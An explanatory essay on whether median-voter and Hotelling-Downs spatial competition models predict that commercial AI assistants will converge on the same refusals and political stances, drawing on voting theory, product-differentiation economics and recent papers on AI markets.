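# Does median-voter logic predict that AI assistants will converge on the same refusals and political stances?

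## What do the median voter theorem and the Comparative Midpoints Model say?

According to the median voter theorem, the favourite option of the voter in the middle defeats every other option in a majority vote, provided that opinions lie along a single line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their own favourite. Political scientists and economists have used this result, and an older argument about competing shops, to explain why rival parties often seem to offer voters much the same thing. A small number of companies sell AI assistants to a very broad public, so one might expect each of them to settle on cautious, centrist behaviour for the same reason that a candidate courts the middle of the electorate. Whether the theory predicts this depends on which part of it one applies.

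An assistant is a deployed product, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, built on a language model, which is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how writing continues. The provider, meaning the company that trains or deploys the assistant, trains the model further on examples of good answers and, in preference training, on comparisons between answers. It also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first words, and may add filters that block certain requests or replies. All of this shapes the assistant's refusals and stances. A refusal may be declining a request, such as one for help with a weapon, or declining to take a position when asked for one. Stances are the positions the assistant does take. Answers, refusals and stances together make up its behaviour profile. The provider chooses some of this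 profile deliberately and inherits the rest from the text and the training, so an assistant's "position" is less deliberately chosen than a candidate's platform.

The phrase "median voter theorem" is also used loosely. Hindmoor, in *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition*, notes that political scientists have come to use it for the argument that parties move to the centre to maximise their vote. The economist Duncan Black proved something narrower in 1948. The Comparative Midpoints Model (CM model), which four political scientists published in 2000, also depends on the median voter, but it starts from the claim that candidates do not converge.

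### Black's theorem

Black's theorem uses a spatial model, in which people and options are points on a line or in a space and people prefer the options nearer to them. For example, a committee of five might have to settle how strict an assistant should be, on a scale from 0 (it answers nearly everything) to 100 (it refuses anything doubtful). The members' favourite points are 10, 30, 40, 70 and 90, so the median member is at 40, with two members on each side. In a vote between 40 and 70, 40 wins by three to two because the members at 10, 30 and 40 are nearer to it. It also beats 30 by three to two, with the votes of the members at 40, 70 and 90, and beats 10 by four to one. No other point on the scale can beat 40.

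Miller (1988) gives a general proof in *Voting*. M is the median person's favourite, and A is any option to the left of M. The median person prefers M to A, and so does everyone whose favourite lies to the right of M, because M lies between A and their favourite. By the definition of the median, these people form a majority, so M beats A. The same argument with left and right swapped shows that M beats any option to its right. M is therefore what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a one-on-one vote.

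This proof requires only that people have single-peaked preferences, whereas the example also had them measure distances. Preferences are single-peaked when each person has one favourite point and, on either side of it, likes options less the further away they are. The result therefore still holds if a member at 70 minds leniency far more than strictness and would choose 100 over 60. Aldrich, in *Duncan Black*, adds the institutional conditions that anyone may propose any option at any time and that each vote is between two options.

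The median wins, not the average. The average of the five favourites is 48, which loses to 40 by three votes to two. If the member at 70 moved to 100, the average would rise to 54, but the committee would still choose 40. How strongly members feel doesn't affect the result either. Miller mentions a common objection to majority rule, that a lukewarm majority can override a minority that cares a great deal.

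Without single-peaked preferences, there may be no winner. Suppose the options are a full answer, a hedged answer and a refusal. One user ranks them in that order. Another likes the hedged answer best, then the refusal, then the full answer. A third prefers a refusal, then a full answer, and ranks the hedged answer last because they dislike half-measures. A full answer then beats a hedged one by two votes to one, a hedged answer beats a refusal, and a refusal beats a full answer, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The third user's ranking causes the cycle, and it is not an unusual one. Miller describes the same cycle with three unnamed alternatives and traces its discovery to Condorcet in the eighteenth century.

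The exact theorem also requires positions to lie on a single line. An assistant can be strict about medicine and relaxed about politics, or lean left on economics and right on crime, so describing its behaviour takes more than one dimension. Miller reports that with two or more dimensions there is almost never a point that is the median in every direction, so for nearly any position, some majority prefers another. He also reports work suggesting that competitive voting still tends to produce more or less centrist choices.

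Black's theorem identifies the option that would win a committee vote if someone proposed it. The committee members aren't competing for anything, so predicting whether rival candidates or firms would each choose to offer that option also requires a theory of what the rivals want.

### Hotelling-Downs convergence

The theory originally described competing sellers. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, considered two sellers on a line, with customers spread evenly along it who pay to carry their purchases home. If one seller has already settled, the other does best to set up close by, on the side with more customers. Distance can represent any quality that varies between products, such as the sweetness of cider, which was Hotelling's example. He thought the same tendency appeared in shoes, in Methodist and Presbyterian churches, and in American politics. The Democrats could move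 toward the Republican position on tariffs without fear of losing convinced free-traders, who would still prefer them to the Republicans. He also observed that under such competition a candidate "replies ambiguously to questions, refuses to take a definite stand in any controversy", which would also describe an AI assistant that declines to take sides.

Osborne (1995), in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, gives a short modern proof for elections. Two candidates who know where the voters are each choose a point on the line. Each prefers winning to tying, and tying to losing. An outcome is stable if neither candidate wants to move. No stable outcome has a loser, because a losing candidate can copy the other's position and tie. If they tie without both being at the median, either can win outright by moving to the median. The only stable outcome therefore has both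 candidates at the median.

The committee of five can serve as an electorate choosing between two candidates, who start at 30 and 70. Each voter prefers the candidate on their side of the midpoint, which is 50, so the candidate at 30 wins by three votes to two. The loser then moves from 70 to 45, which lowers the midpoint to 37.5, and the voter at 40 switches to that candidate. The first candidate responds by moving to 42, and the second by moving to 41. They stop moving when both are at 40, where neither can do better than tie.

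Median-voter logic predicts that both competitors will move to the median, wherever it is. If most users of assistants want frank answers to awkward questions, it predicts that both will become franker. Refusing to take a position is also different from taking a middle position, and the median user may want a moderate answer rather than silence. Convergence therefore implies caution only if the median user wants caution, which has to be established separately.

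Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, turned the shopkeepers' argument into a theory of government. In his theory, parties adopt policies only to win office, as firms make products to sell them. If most voters are in the middle of a scale from 0 to 100, a party that starts at 25 and another that starts at 75 both move toward 50. But Downs added that voters at the extremes may stay home once the parties grow too alike, so convergence depends on where the voters are. If they cluster at the two ends, a party that moves toward the center loses more supporters at its own end than it gains in the middle, and the parties move apart.

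Suppose four voters are at 10, two at 50 and four at 90, and voters stay home if the nearest party is more than 30 points away. If both parties are at 50, only the two centrists vote. If one party moves to 40, it gains the four voters at 10, loses the two centrists, and wins four votes to two. If its rival wants as many votes as possible, it moves to 60, and each party gets five votes. The parties then stay at 40 and 60, even though the median is still 50, provided that neither can leap over the other. Downs rules out leaping because he argues that voters would consider such a party unreliable.

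Researchers have found many more such cases in the half century since. In *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, Grofman (2004) separates the standard argument into fifteen assumptions and examines what happens when each one fails. The five below matter most.

| Assumption | What Grofman expects when it fails |
|---|---|
| There are only two parties | The basic argument for convergence no longer goes through. Two parties may also keep apart on purpose, to leave no room for a third between them. |
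| Policies lie on one dimension | Parties compete by stressing the issues on which voters already trust them. |
| The election chooses one winner | Voters who fill several offices may balance one party against another, which gives support to parties away from the median. |
| Voters choose whoever is nearest | Loyalty to a party, or trust in a sitting member, lets a candidate stand off the median and survive. |
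| Candidates care only about winning | Candidates with aims of their own give up some chance of victory for a policy they prefer. |

Primary elections, in which each party's supporters first choose its candidate, can also make candidates diverge. Grofman illustrates this with a model by the political scientist Anthony McGann. Voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and split into two parties at a point x, so the left-hand party's median is x/2 and the right-hand party's is (1 + x)/2. The split is stable when the voter at x is equally far from both medians, so that x − x/2 = (1 + x)/2 − x, which gives x = 1/2. The party medians are then 1/4 and 3/4, and candidates who must please their own party first are pulled toward those points and away from the centre.

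Grofman concludes that, in general, violating almost any of the assumptions is likely to produce some divergence instead of convergence. He accepts that competition pulls parties toward the center, but thinks other forces partly or largely offset that pull. He reads the American evidence as showing that candidates are much closer to their own party's median than to the electorate's, with some shift toward potential swing voters.

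Osborne's survey gives a milder impression. He starts from the observation that the two main parties under plurality rule usually hold similar, though not identical, positions, and he finds that some of the theorem's assumptions hardly matter. Both candidates still end up at the median if they announce their positions in turn instead of at once, or if voters' preferences are somewhat lopsided. The disagreement is partly about what to compare the parties' positions with. Someone who expected two parties to stand at 10 and 90 would call 40 and 60 similar, while someone who expected both at 50 would call them far apart. Any claim that assistants have "converged" also depends on the baseline.

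### The Comparative Midpoints Model

Americans often vote for a presidential candidate from one party and a House candidate from the other on the same ballot. Whole districts also split, giving one party a majority for president and the other a majority for the House. In *A New Look at Split-Ticket Outcomes for House and President*, Grofman, Koetzle and colleagues (2000) try to explain which districts split and in which direction.

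Their premise, which they call "contra Downs", is that candidates of opposite parties do not usually offer the same policies within a constituency. They cite strong evidence for this. Each American state elects two senators, and when the two come from opposite parties, their voting records have differed on average by more than 40 points on the 100-point ADA scale, a rating by the liberal group Americans for Democratic Action. Both senators answer to the same electorate with the same median voter, so full convergence would have made their records nearly identical.

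Grofman and colleagues add to this premise that districts differ in where their median voter stands, and that candidates adapt to the district. A Democrat in a conservative district will be more conservative than most Democrats, though still to the left of the local Republican. In general, they expect each candidate to stand somewhere between the median of the party's own local voters and the median of the whole constituency.

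In a fairly conservative district, the median voter might be at 60 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). If the Democratic candidate for president is at 30 and the Republican at 70, the midpoint between them is 50. The median voter is on the Republican side of it, 10 points from the Republican and 30 from the Democrat, so the district votes Republican for president. If the local Democratic candidate for the House is at 50 and the Republican at 80, the midpoint is 65. The same voter is on the Democratic side of that midpoint, 10 points from the Democrat and 20 from the Republican, so the district votes Democratic for the House.

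Voters below 50 choose the Democrat in both races, voters above 65 choose the Republican in both, and voters between 50 and 65 split their tickets. The district splits because its median voter is in that middle group. Brunell and Grofman's *Testing sincere versus strategic split-ticket voting at the aggregate level* states the general rule that a district gives a split result when its median voter is on the Democratic side of one midpoint and the Republican side of the other. A liberal district can split the opposite way. If its median voter is at 40 and its House candidates are at 20 and 50, the local midpoint is 35, so the district elects the Republican to the House. In the other race, it votes for the Democrat at 30 over the Republican at 70.

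In the CM model, the voter at 60 simply picks the nearer candidate in each of two races, and that candidate belongs to a different party each time. The policy-balancing model, an influential rival explanation, instead has moderate voters deliberately pair a president of one party with a Congress of the other so that policy ends up somewhere in between. The CM explanation requires candidates of the same party to differ from place to place. Brunell and Grofman compare the opposite case to a chain of hamburger restaurants. If Democrats were the same product in every district, and Republicans were too, split results would disappear except for accidents such as candidates' personalities.

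Grofman and colleagues tested the model on the eight presidential elections from 1964 to 1992. They had no direct measure of each district's median voter, so they used the ADA score of whoever won the House seat as a proxy. Democratic winners' records tend to lie to the left of their districts and Republicans' to the right, so they analysed the two parties separately. If the model is right, a Democrat with a conservative record signals a conservative district, which should often vote Republican for president. The table gives the share of districts with unified outcomes, where the same party won both the House seat and the presidential vote.

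| House winner's record | Democratic winners, unified | Republican winners, unified |
|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 74.6% of 668 | 62.5% of 8 |
| Liberal | 50.1% of 499 | 58.5% of 53 |
| Moderate | 45.9% of 351 | 80.2% of 101 |
| Conservative | 42.9% of 226 | 80.0% of 250 |
| Very conservative | 40.0% of 280 | 84.9% of 939 |

Both columns move in the direction the model predicts, falling from 74.6% to 40.0% for Democrats and rising from 62.5% to 84.9% for Republicans. Most of the Democratic fall comes between the very liberal and liberal categories, and the Republican figures dip before they rise. There are only eight very liberal Republicans, so a different result in one district would change their figure by more than twelve percentage points. The 53 liberal Republicans, at 58.5%, are a safer basis for the comparison.

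The pattern also appears in each individual election, but its size varies widely. Among Democratic winners, the gap between the most liberal and the most conservative districts was only 5.8 percentage points in 1976 and 75.4 in 1988. (Grofman and colleagues reverse the direction of these yearly gaps in one passage, but their counts make it clear.) They attribute the small 1976 gap to Jimmy Carter, the Democratic nominee, because many conservative southerners regarded him as one of their own, which is a reason for voting that no position on a left-right line captures.

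A weakness of the test is that it never locates a midpoint. It checks for a pattern that midpoints would produce, but much the same pattern would appear under the vaguer explanation that conservative places vote Republican for president and keep a familiar conservative Democrat in the House. Grofman and colleagues concede that some readers may find their main conclusion obvious.

The later study by Brunell and Grofman is a stronger test because the rival theories predict opposite results. As the parties move apart, split districts should become more common if voters balance, but rarer if voters just choose the nearer candidate, since liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats are then harder to find. Over the 27 presidential elections from 1900 to 2004, the distance between the parties in the House and the number of split districts had a correlation of −0.61, which favours the view that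 voters choose the nearer candidate. The relationship remained negative when Brunell and Grofman controlled for incumbency advantage and presidential landslides. With 27 observations the evidence is only suggestive, and they acknowledge that district totals cannot rule out balancing by individual voters.

The CM model keeps Black's median voter as the person who decides but does not assume that candidates converge. It takes the candidates' positions as given and works out who wins. Applied to assistants, it predicts which one a majority would prefer, not that they will become alike. If the public's median stood at 60 on the scale of strictness, a majority would favour the stricter of two assistants at 30 and 70, but the more permissive of two at 50 and 80, with no change in the public's views. The model does not predict whether the provider of the losing assistant would then move toward 60.

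Anyone who expects assistants to become alike because they compete for the same public is therefore relying on Hotelling-Downs convergence, and has to defend its assumptions. Some of those assumptions look doubtful in a market where more than two sellers compete on price as well as position, and where users who dislike the majority's preferred assistant can use another.

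## What changes when people choose products instead of electing one winner?

The election model can be applied to AI assistants by treating users as voters, providers as candidates, and a behaviour profile as a platform. Success is harder to translate, because a candidate needs more votes than anyone else, while a provider needs only enough users or revenue to cover its costs.

| Election model | Market for assistants | Where the fit is poor |
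|---|---|---|
| Each voter casts one vote | Each user picks an assistant | People can use several assistants or none, and some pay far more than others. |
| Two candidates | Competing providers | There are more than two, and their products differ in quality. |
| A platform on one line | A behaviour profile | Caution and political stance are separate matters, and both can vary from task to task. |
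| Victory | Users or revenue | A minority of users can support a business. |
| No prices | Subscriptions, usage fees, free versions | A user may accept a worse fit at a lower price. |

Most people can choose their own AI assistant, but some choices are still collective, as when an employer buys one assistant for its whole staff. If the staff voted between two assistants, the one closer to the median employee's preferences would win.

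### Two providers can still meet in the middle

Letting people choose their own product does not by itself end convergence. Suppose users are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (a very permissive assistant) to 100 (a very strict one), prices are equal, and everyone uses the nearest product. Two providers at 30 and 70 each get half the users, but if the first moves to 60, it gets 65%. As with two candidates, each provider can keep gaining users by changing its position until both are at 50.

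When people choose products instead of electing one winner, it is much easier for a provider to stand apart from its rivals. If users are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and choose the nearest provider, providers at 50 and 90 split them 70 to 30, because the midpoint is 70. A 30% share would lose a two-candidate election, but a company with that share of a large market may do very well.

The provider at 90 could still raise its share to 49.5% by moving to 51, so it stays only if it cares about something besides the number of its users. Conviction is one possible reason, and it has more effect in a market than in an election. Osborne shows that two candidates who care only about policy, not about holding office, still both end up at the median if their preferred policies lie on opposite sides of it and they know where the voters are. A candidate who stays at 90 loses, and the winner's policy applies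 to everyone, whereas a provider that stays at 90 still supplies a strict assistant to the users nearest to it. Those are 30% of users while its rival is at 50, and fewer if the rival moves closer.

### More than two providers

The meeting in the middle also depends on there being exactly two competitors. Eaton and Lipsey (1972), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered*, which they published in its final form in 1975, found that firms cluster at a single point only in that case. Avin, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Fault-Tolerant Hotelling Games*, restate their results for customers who lie evenly along the line. An arrangement is stable if it meets two conditions:

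- The outermost firm on each side has another firm right beside it. Otherwise it could gain by moving inward.
- No firm's whole market is smaller than the market another firm has on one of its sides. Otherwise the smaller firm could move next to the other and take that side.

Three providers cannot meet both conditions. The two outer providers have to be right next to the middle one, which leaves it with almost no users. If they are at 49, 50 and 51, the provider at 50 gets 1% of users and can get 48.5% by moving to 48. The provider at 49 is then in the middle, so it moves too, and the positions never settle.

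Four providers do settle, in pairs at 25 and 75, with a quarter of the users each. A provider that moved between the pairs would get half of the 50-point gap, which is still 25%, so it would gain nothing. Every assistant would then have a near copy, but there would be two distinct kinds, and someone who compared only the two at 25 would wrongly conclude that all the assistants had converged. Five providers settle in pairs near 17 and 83 with a single one at 50, which gets a third of the users while the others get a sixth each. For six or more, there are many stable arrangements.

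These exact positions are stable only under narrow conditions. *General distribution of consumers in pure Hotelling games* (2016) proves that four firms can settle only in pairs at the lower and upper quartiles of customers, and only if the median customer is exactly halfway between the two. If the quartiles are at 30 and 70 but the median is at 40, more than a quarter of users lie between 30 and the midpoint of 50. Either provider at 30 can then gain users by moving slightly toward the midpoint, so the arrangement breaks up. Even a slight, steady tilt in the distribution of customers rules out stability for any number of firms above two. We therefore shouldn't expect to find real assistants at 25 and 75. The more robust lesson is that when several providers share one position and opinion varies smoothly around it, at least one of them can gain by moving away.

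The outcome becomes predictable again with many competitors. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* that if people's favourites fall on a limited number of positions, competitors end up distributed in approximately the same proportions as the favourites, and the mismatch shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of competitors. Suppose 30% of users want a permissive assistant, 60% a moderate one and 10% a strict one. Twenty providers would split into groups of 6, 12 and 2, each provider with 5% of the market, and any provider that switched groups would end up with less. Two providers serving the same users would both offer the moderate assistant, leaving 40% of users without the kind they wanted.

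All of this supposes that competitors work out their best position, but they might instead imitate whoever is ahead. *Replicating Electoral Success* (Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues) studies elections in which each new generation of candidates copies the positions of earlier winners. When voters are evenly distributed and each election has two, three or four candidates, the candidates converge on the centre. With five or more they don't, and in simulations they tend to form two clusters, around 25 and 75 on the 0-to-100 scale. The reason is that once every candidate is between 25 and 75, any candidate with rivals on both sides gets less than a quarter of the vote, so only the leftmost or rightmost can win. Copying the market leader could therefore make a few assistants alike even where working out the best position would not. But copying only the winner makes more sense in an election,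 where second place wins nothing, than in a market, where the runner-up may also be worth copying.

### Competition on price

Hotelling's sellers chose prices as well as locations, and he thought they would still crowd together. D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that he was wrong. When two sellers are close together, each can capture the whole market by slightly undercutting the other, so no pair of prices is stable unless they share the same spot, where the price falls to zero. For sellers placed symmetrically at different spots, stable prices exist only if both are in the outer quarters of the line.

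They then changed one assumption, making a customer's inconvenience grow with the square of the distance instead of the distance itself. With this change, stable prices exist wherever the sellers are, and each seller always earns more by moving away from the other. The following figures come from applying their formulas to two assistants. They assume that the rival is at 75, that running an assistant costs nothing, and that a user at one end of the scale would pay $40 to avoid an assistant at the other end.

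| First provider's position | Its price | Its share of users | Its revenue per 100 users in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $14.70 | 52.5% | $772 |
| 25 | $20.00 | 50.0% | $1,000 |
| 0 | $27.50 | 45.8% | $1,260 |

Moving inward from 25 to 40 wins the provider a few more users, as in the election model. But it makes the two products easier to swap for each other, so the price the provider can charge falls by more than a quarter. Moving out to 0 loses users but raises revenue. The rival has the same incentive, so the two end up at 0 and 100.

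This result reverses the median-voter prediction, but it doesn't establish that real providers will move to the extremes. Bester, de Palma and colleagues (1991), in *The Missing Equilibria in Hotelling's Location Game*, point out that the result implicitly assumes each firm is assigned its own half of the line. Without that assumption, neither firm knows which end the other will take, and there are stable outcomes in which the firms choose locations at random, sometimes fail to coordinate, and do not reliably end up far apart.

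The number of dimensions matters even more for assistants. *The Max-Min-Min Principle of Product Differentiation* (Ansari, Economides and Steckel, 1996) models two firms whose products have two or three attributes. In every stable outcome, the firms differ as much as possible on one attribute and match on all the others. One difference is enough to keep prices up, and each firm does best by matching its rival on everything else. Two assistants could thus differ sharply in how much initiative they take while refusing the same requests and giving the same careful answer about abortion. To predict political variety from price competition, one has to explain why providers would choose to differ on politics rather than on another attribute.

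Many features could be that attribute. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists speed, cost, accompanying tools, and the ability to handle images, audio or video. It also lists differences in behaviour between models of similar capability, including caution, initiative, willingness to make assumptions, and censorship in Chinese models. The paper concludes that similar benchmark scores do not make models perfect substitutes, which supports the economics of differentiation but does not show which difference users would pay for.

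### A provider that chooses between false alarms and misses

*Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025) comes closest to treating caution as a position in a market with prices. In its model, two AI firms each have a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate. For refusals, a false positive would be a harmless request that the assistant turns down, and a false negative would be a harmful one that it answers. Kumar's own examples include medical diagnosis, content filtering and invented answers, where a scientist might prefer "I don't know" to a confident fabrication.

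In the version that matters here, a user's cost from an assistant is

α × (false positive rate) + (1 − α) × (false negative rate) + price,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and differs from user to user. Someone with a high α mostly minds needless refusals, and someone with a low α mostly minds misses. Each user takes the cheaper assistant by this measure.

Suppose assistant A makes each kind of error 20% of the time, while B has 10% false positives and 30% false negatives. A is the more careful one. Kumar's formulas give both a price of 0.10 and half the users, so each earns 0.050 per user in the market. A can now improve in either of two ways:

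| A's improvement | A's price | A's share | A's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 50.0% | 0.050 |
| False positives fall from 20% to 15% | 0.083 | 55.6% | 0.046 |
| False negatives fall from 20% to 15% | 0.133 | 53.3% | 0.071 |

If A fixes its weakness, it gains users but earns less money, because B responds to the closer rivalry by cutting its price. If A extends its lead instead, it gains users and earns more. Kumar proves that this holds generally when each firm is better on one kind of error, so both firms do best by investing where they already lead. Users as a group lose from this specialisation because prices rise.

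The result depends on users having opposite priorities. If everyone minded both errors equally, only the total error rate would matter, and the firms could not attract different users by making different errors. Kumar also assumes that there are only two firms and every user buys from one of them.

The model also leaves out harm to people other than the user, which matters for refusals of dangerous requests. When an assistant wrongly refuses to help with an essay, the user loses out, but when it helps someone make a weapon, the victims are other people. Users may therefore have little reason to pay for an assistant that helps with fewer dangerous requests, so caution has to come from the provider's principles or its fear of scandal, liability or regulation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a related problem even with everyday errors, such as bad advice to customers.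 A company that supplies a model to competing businesses may invest too little in safety because its fees don't capture all of the benefit. The paper assumes that more safety is always better, so it covers how much providers spend on safety, not which position they take.

### Users who can walk away, pay more or use several

Hotelling's model assumes that customers always buy, however far away the nearest seller is, but real people can do without an assistant. Suppose users accept only a product within 20 points of their favourite, and one provider sits at 50, where it serves everyone from 30 to 70. If a second provider also chooses 50, the two share those users and each gets 20% of the population. If it chooses 80 instead, it gets everyone from the midpoint of 65 up to 100, which is 35%. The first provider can then gain users by moving to 40, where it serves everyone from 20 to 60. Each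 now has 40%, the most that any single product can reach, so neither has a reason to move again.

This resembles Downs's argument that extreme voters stay home when parties grow too alike, but users abstain for a different reason. In the models of costly voting that Osborne surveys, people vote only if they see enough difference between the candidates to justify the trip. If both candidates take the same position, nobody votes and the candidates tie. Two identical assistants would still attract every user who liked that kind of assistant. Users stay away when a product is too far from what they want, so assistants that converge on 50 lose the people at 10 and 90 and keep the people in the middle.

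Willingness to pay also affects which position is most profitable, because a market, unlike a majority vote, gives more weight to people who care more. Suppose that 80 users at 50 would pay $5 a month and 20 users at 90 would pay $40, and that neither group wants the other's product. Two providers at 50 would share at most $400 a month, while one that moved to 90 could collect $800 from a quarter as many people. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) argues that if people prefer different models at the same price, a provider without the most capable model can still attract substantial demand and charge extra. It found early signs of such differences in how users switched models. Anthropic's Sonnet models, for example, seemed to replace one another but not other companies' models. The paper did not establish which features users were choosing between, so the switching could reflect the models' coding skill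 as easily as their caution.

Multi-homing, the use of several competing products side by side, can both weaken and strengthen a provider's reason to differ from its rivals. If people used every assistant within 20 points of their preferred position, a provider at 50 would reach 40% of them even if a rival took the same position, though the two would have to share those users' time. But people have little reason to open a second assistant that answers just as the first does. *Demand for LLMs* interprets the multi-homing it found across four popular apps as a hint that different models serve different uses.

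*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) offers a formal argument for variety. It models a user who consults several AI providers, none of which shares the user's goals. Its central assumption is that some weighted mixture of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own. For example, if a user cares equally about frankness and caution, and one provider puts 80% of the weight on frankness while another puts 80% on caution, an equal mixture of the two matches the user. If both providers put 80% on caution, no mixture does. Under the model's further conditions, the user can do as well by consulting the mismatched providers as by consulting one perfectly matched assistant. Users therefore have a reason to want assistants that differ, but this alone doesn't motivate providers to supply them.

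### What pushes providers back together

Price competition discourages firms from taking similar positions, because similar products lead to price wars. Price wars become less likely if people have strong preferences unrelated to position, such as a liking for one interface or a habit of using one app. De Palma, Ginsburgh and colleagues (1985) found that firms then cluster together when these preferences vary enough between people, in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity*.

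The mechanism is easiest to see in the logit model, a standard way of representing choices that are partly unpredictable. Each user adds a personal bonus to each product, and a number μ measures how widely the bonuses vary. If two firms stand at the same point and have no costs, the stable price is 2μ. When μ is zero, both charge nothing, as in the price war of d'Aspremont and colleagues. When μ is $10, both charge $20 even though their positions are identical, because a small price cut no longer wins over everyone. The firms have less need to stand apart to protect their prices, and the middle is attractive again because it is close to the most people. An assistant with loyal users can therefore have the same politics as its rivals without setting off a price war.

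When everyone agrees that one product is better, competitors may never settle into fixed positions. Eiselt's *A Hotelling Model with Differential Weights and Moving Costs* considers two firms, one of which is more attractive at any given distance. The stronger firm does best by taking the same position as the weaker one, since it then wins nearly all the customers, while the weaker firm does best by moving away. In Eiselt's example, where the stronger firm is twice as attractive, the weaker one ends up jumping between points a third of the way from each end, and the stronger one follows it each time. Only moving costs can stop this cycle. For assistants, those costs would include retraining a model and surprising the people who liked the old behaviour. Any similarity in this model comes from the stronger firm copying the weaker one, which tries to stay different.

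Median-voter logic applies more directly when products are free, because providers don't need to differentiate themselves to protect their prices. If each user brings in the same amount of advertising revenue, a provider earns in proportion to its users, so two such providers converge on the median just as two vote-seekers do. Gabszewicz, Laussel and Sonnac argued in 2001 that newspapers that depend heavily on advertising cut their price to readers and moderate their politics to reach more of them. Their argument doesn't require any advertiser to object to a political opinion. It doesn't strictly require advertising either, because investors who pay for user growth create the same incentive.

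Assistants combine these ways of earning money, in a mix that varies between providers. Many people use a free version, some subscribe, and businesses often pay by the amount of text that a model processes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a user survey in which 92.7% of people who used the Chinese assistant DeepSeek paid nothing for it. The pull toward the median should be strongest in free products for the general public and weakest in products for specialists who pay well. A provider that trains one model for both groups has to compromise between them. With four free assistants instead of two, the prediction would again be two pairs rather than one cluster.

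### When one kind of user dominates

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) replaces the line with scores that each type of user gives each AI model. Platforms choose a model from a common pool, and users go to the platform whose model they score highest. A platform earns its share of the users multiplied by the score they give. The paper's examples of platforms include cloud services and design tools, which license models from others, but a provider choosing a behaviour profile faces the same kind of decision.

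They compare two cases, each with two platforms, two AI models and two equally large groups of users:

| | Group A's scores | Group B's scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Model 1: 0.90, Model 2: 0.85 | Model 1: 0.35, Model 2: 0.80 | The platforms choose different models |
| Case 2 | Model 1: 0.60, Model 2: 0.70 | Model 1: 0.65, Model 2: 0.95 | Both platforms choose Model 2 |

Model 2 is better on average by 0.20 in both cases. In case 1, the platform with Model 1 attracts all of group A and earns half of 0.90, or 0.45. If it switched to Model 2, it would split all users with its rival and earn about 0.41. In case 2, Model 1 is nobody's favourite, so a platform offering it against a rival with Model 2 would have no users. A product that is worse on average can therefore survive if a sizeable group likes it best.

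Wei and colleagues also work out how large a majority has to be before everyone serves it. Let ρ be the smallest lead that one AI model has over the others among the dominant type of user, and let Γ be the largest gap between that model and any other among everyone else. All platforms choosing the dominant type's favourite is stable if that type's share of users is at least

1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ).

If the two gaps are equal, the dominant type needs two thirds of the market. If the gap among the minority is three times as large, the dominant type needs about 86%. A market may therefore need a much larger majority than the bare one that settles an election before it stops serving the rest, and the threshold rises with how strongly the minority feels.

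Having more models to choose from doesn't always help the minority either. In another of their examples, when a third AI model that is fairly good for everyone is added, both platforms adopt it, and the average quality users receive falls from 0.85 to 0.84.

### What leaderboards reward

Providers also compete for places on public rankings, where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines whether this competition makes AI models alike. It assumes that developers divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and creative writing, and that each wants to win as many comparisons as possible without spending too much. If investment yields the same gains for every developer, there is a stable outcome in which they all build the same mixture of skills. If one developer gains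 more from work on mathematics and another from work on writing, they may specialise completely.

Their data, from the ranking site LM Arena between March 2024 and September 2026, show both tendencies. Developers improved most where they lagged. Each additional 10 points behind the leader was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top-ranked and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%. Yet in 29 of 104 developer-skill combinations, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Overall specialisation rose and then declined. Meanwhile, usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, became less concentrated.

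Kumar's firms do best by extending their strengths, while these developers mostly repaired their weaknesses. The two findings are compatible because Kumar's firms balance attracting more users against charging a higher price, and rankings do not include price. Neither finding establishes what happens to political stances or refusals. Nearly everyone wants a model that is better at mathematics, so developers can catch up there without choosing between groups of users. Models can therefore converge in skill however much people disagree about what an assistant should say. Raman and colleagues also caution that their data do not show that the rankings caused the pattern.

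### Different assistants for different tasks

The models so far explain where providers position themselves, while the Comparative Midpoints Model takes those positions as given and explains which users choose which provider. When the model is applied to assistants, a group of users replaces the congressional district, and two tasks replace the offices of president and House member.

Suppose the users in a group are spread evenly between 20 and 70 on a scale of caution, so their median is 45. On coding, assistant A is at 20 because it changes files without asking, and assistant B is at 60 because it checks first, so the midpoint between them is 40. On political questions, A is at 40 and B is at 70 because it hedges heavily, so the midpoint is 55.

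| Users' favourite point | Share of the group | Coding | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | 40% | A | A |
| 40 to 55 | 30% | B | A |
| 55 to 70 | 30% | B | B |

In the group, 60% choose B for coding and 70% choose A for political questions. The users between 40 and 55 want the same degree of caution on both, but the assistant closer to that preference differs, so they use one for coding and the other for politics.

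The split occurs only if the midpoint moves between tasks. If A stood at 30 and B at 70 on everything, the midpoint would always be 50 and nobody would have a reason to switch. An assistant that is equally cautious about everything, with a rival that also keeps to its own fixed level of caution, is like Brunell and Grofman's chain of identical hamburger restaurants.

The majority's preference also binds the minority less when people choose products. A district elects one House member, and the minority has to live with the result. In this group, the 40% of users who code with A can keep doing so unless an employer or a school makes one choice for everyone. The political model explains split results for whole districts, whereas the interesting splits among assistants are within individual people.

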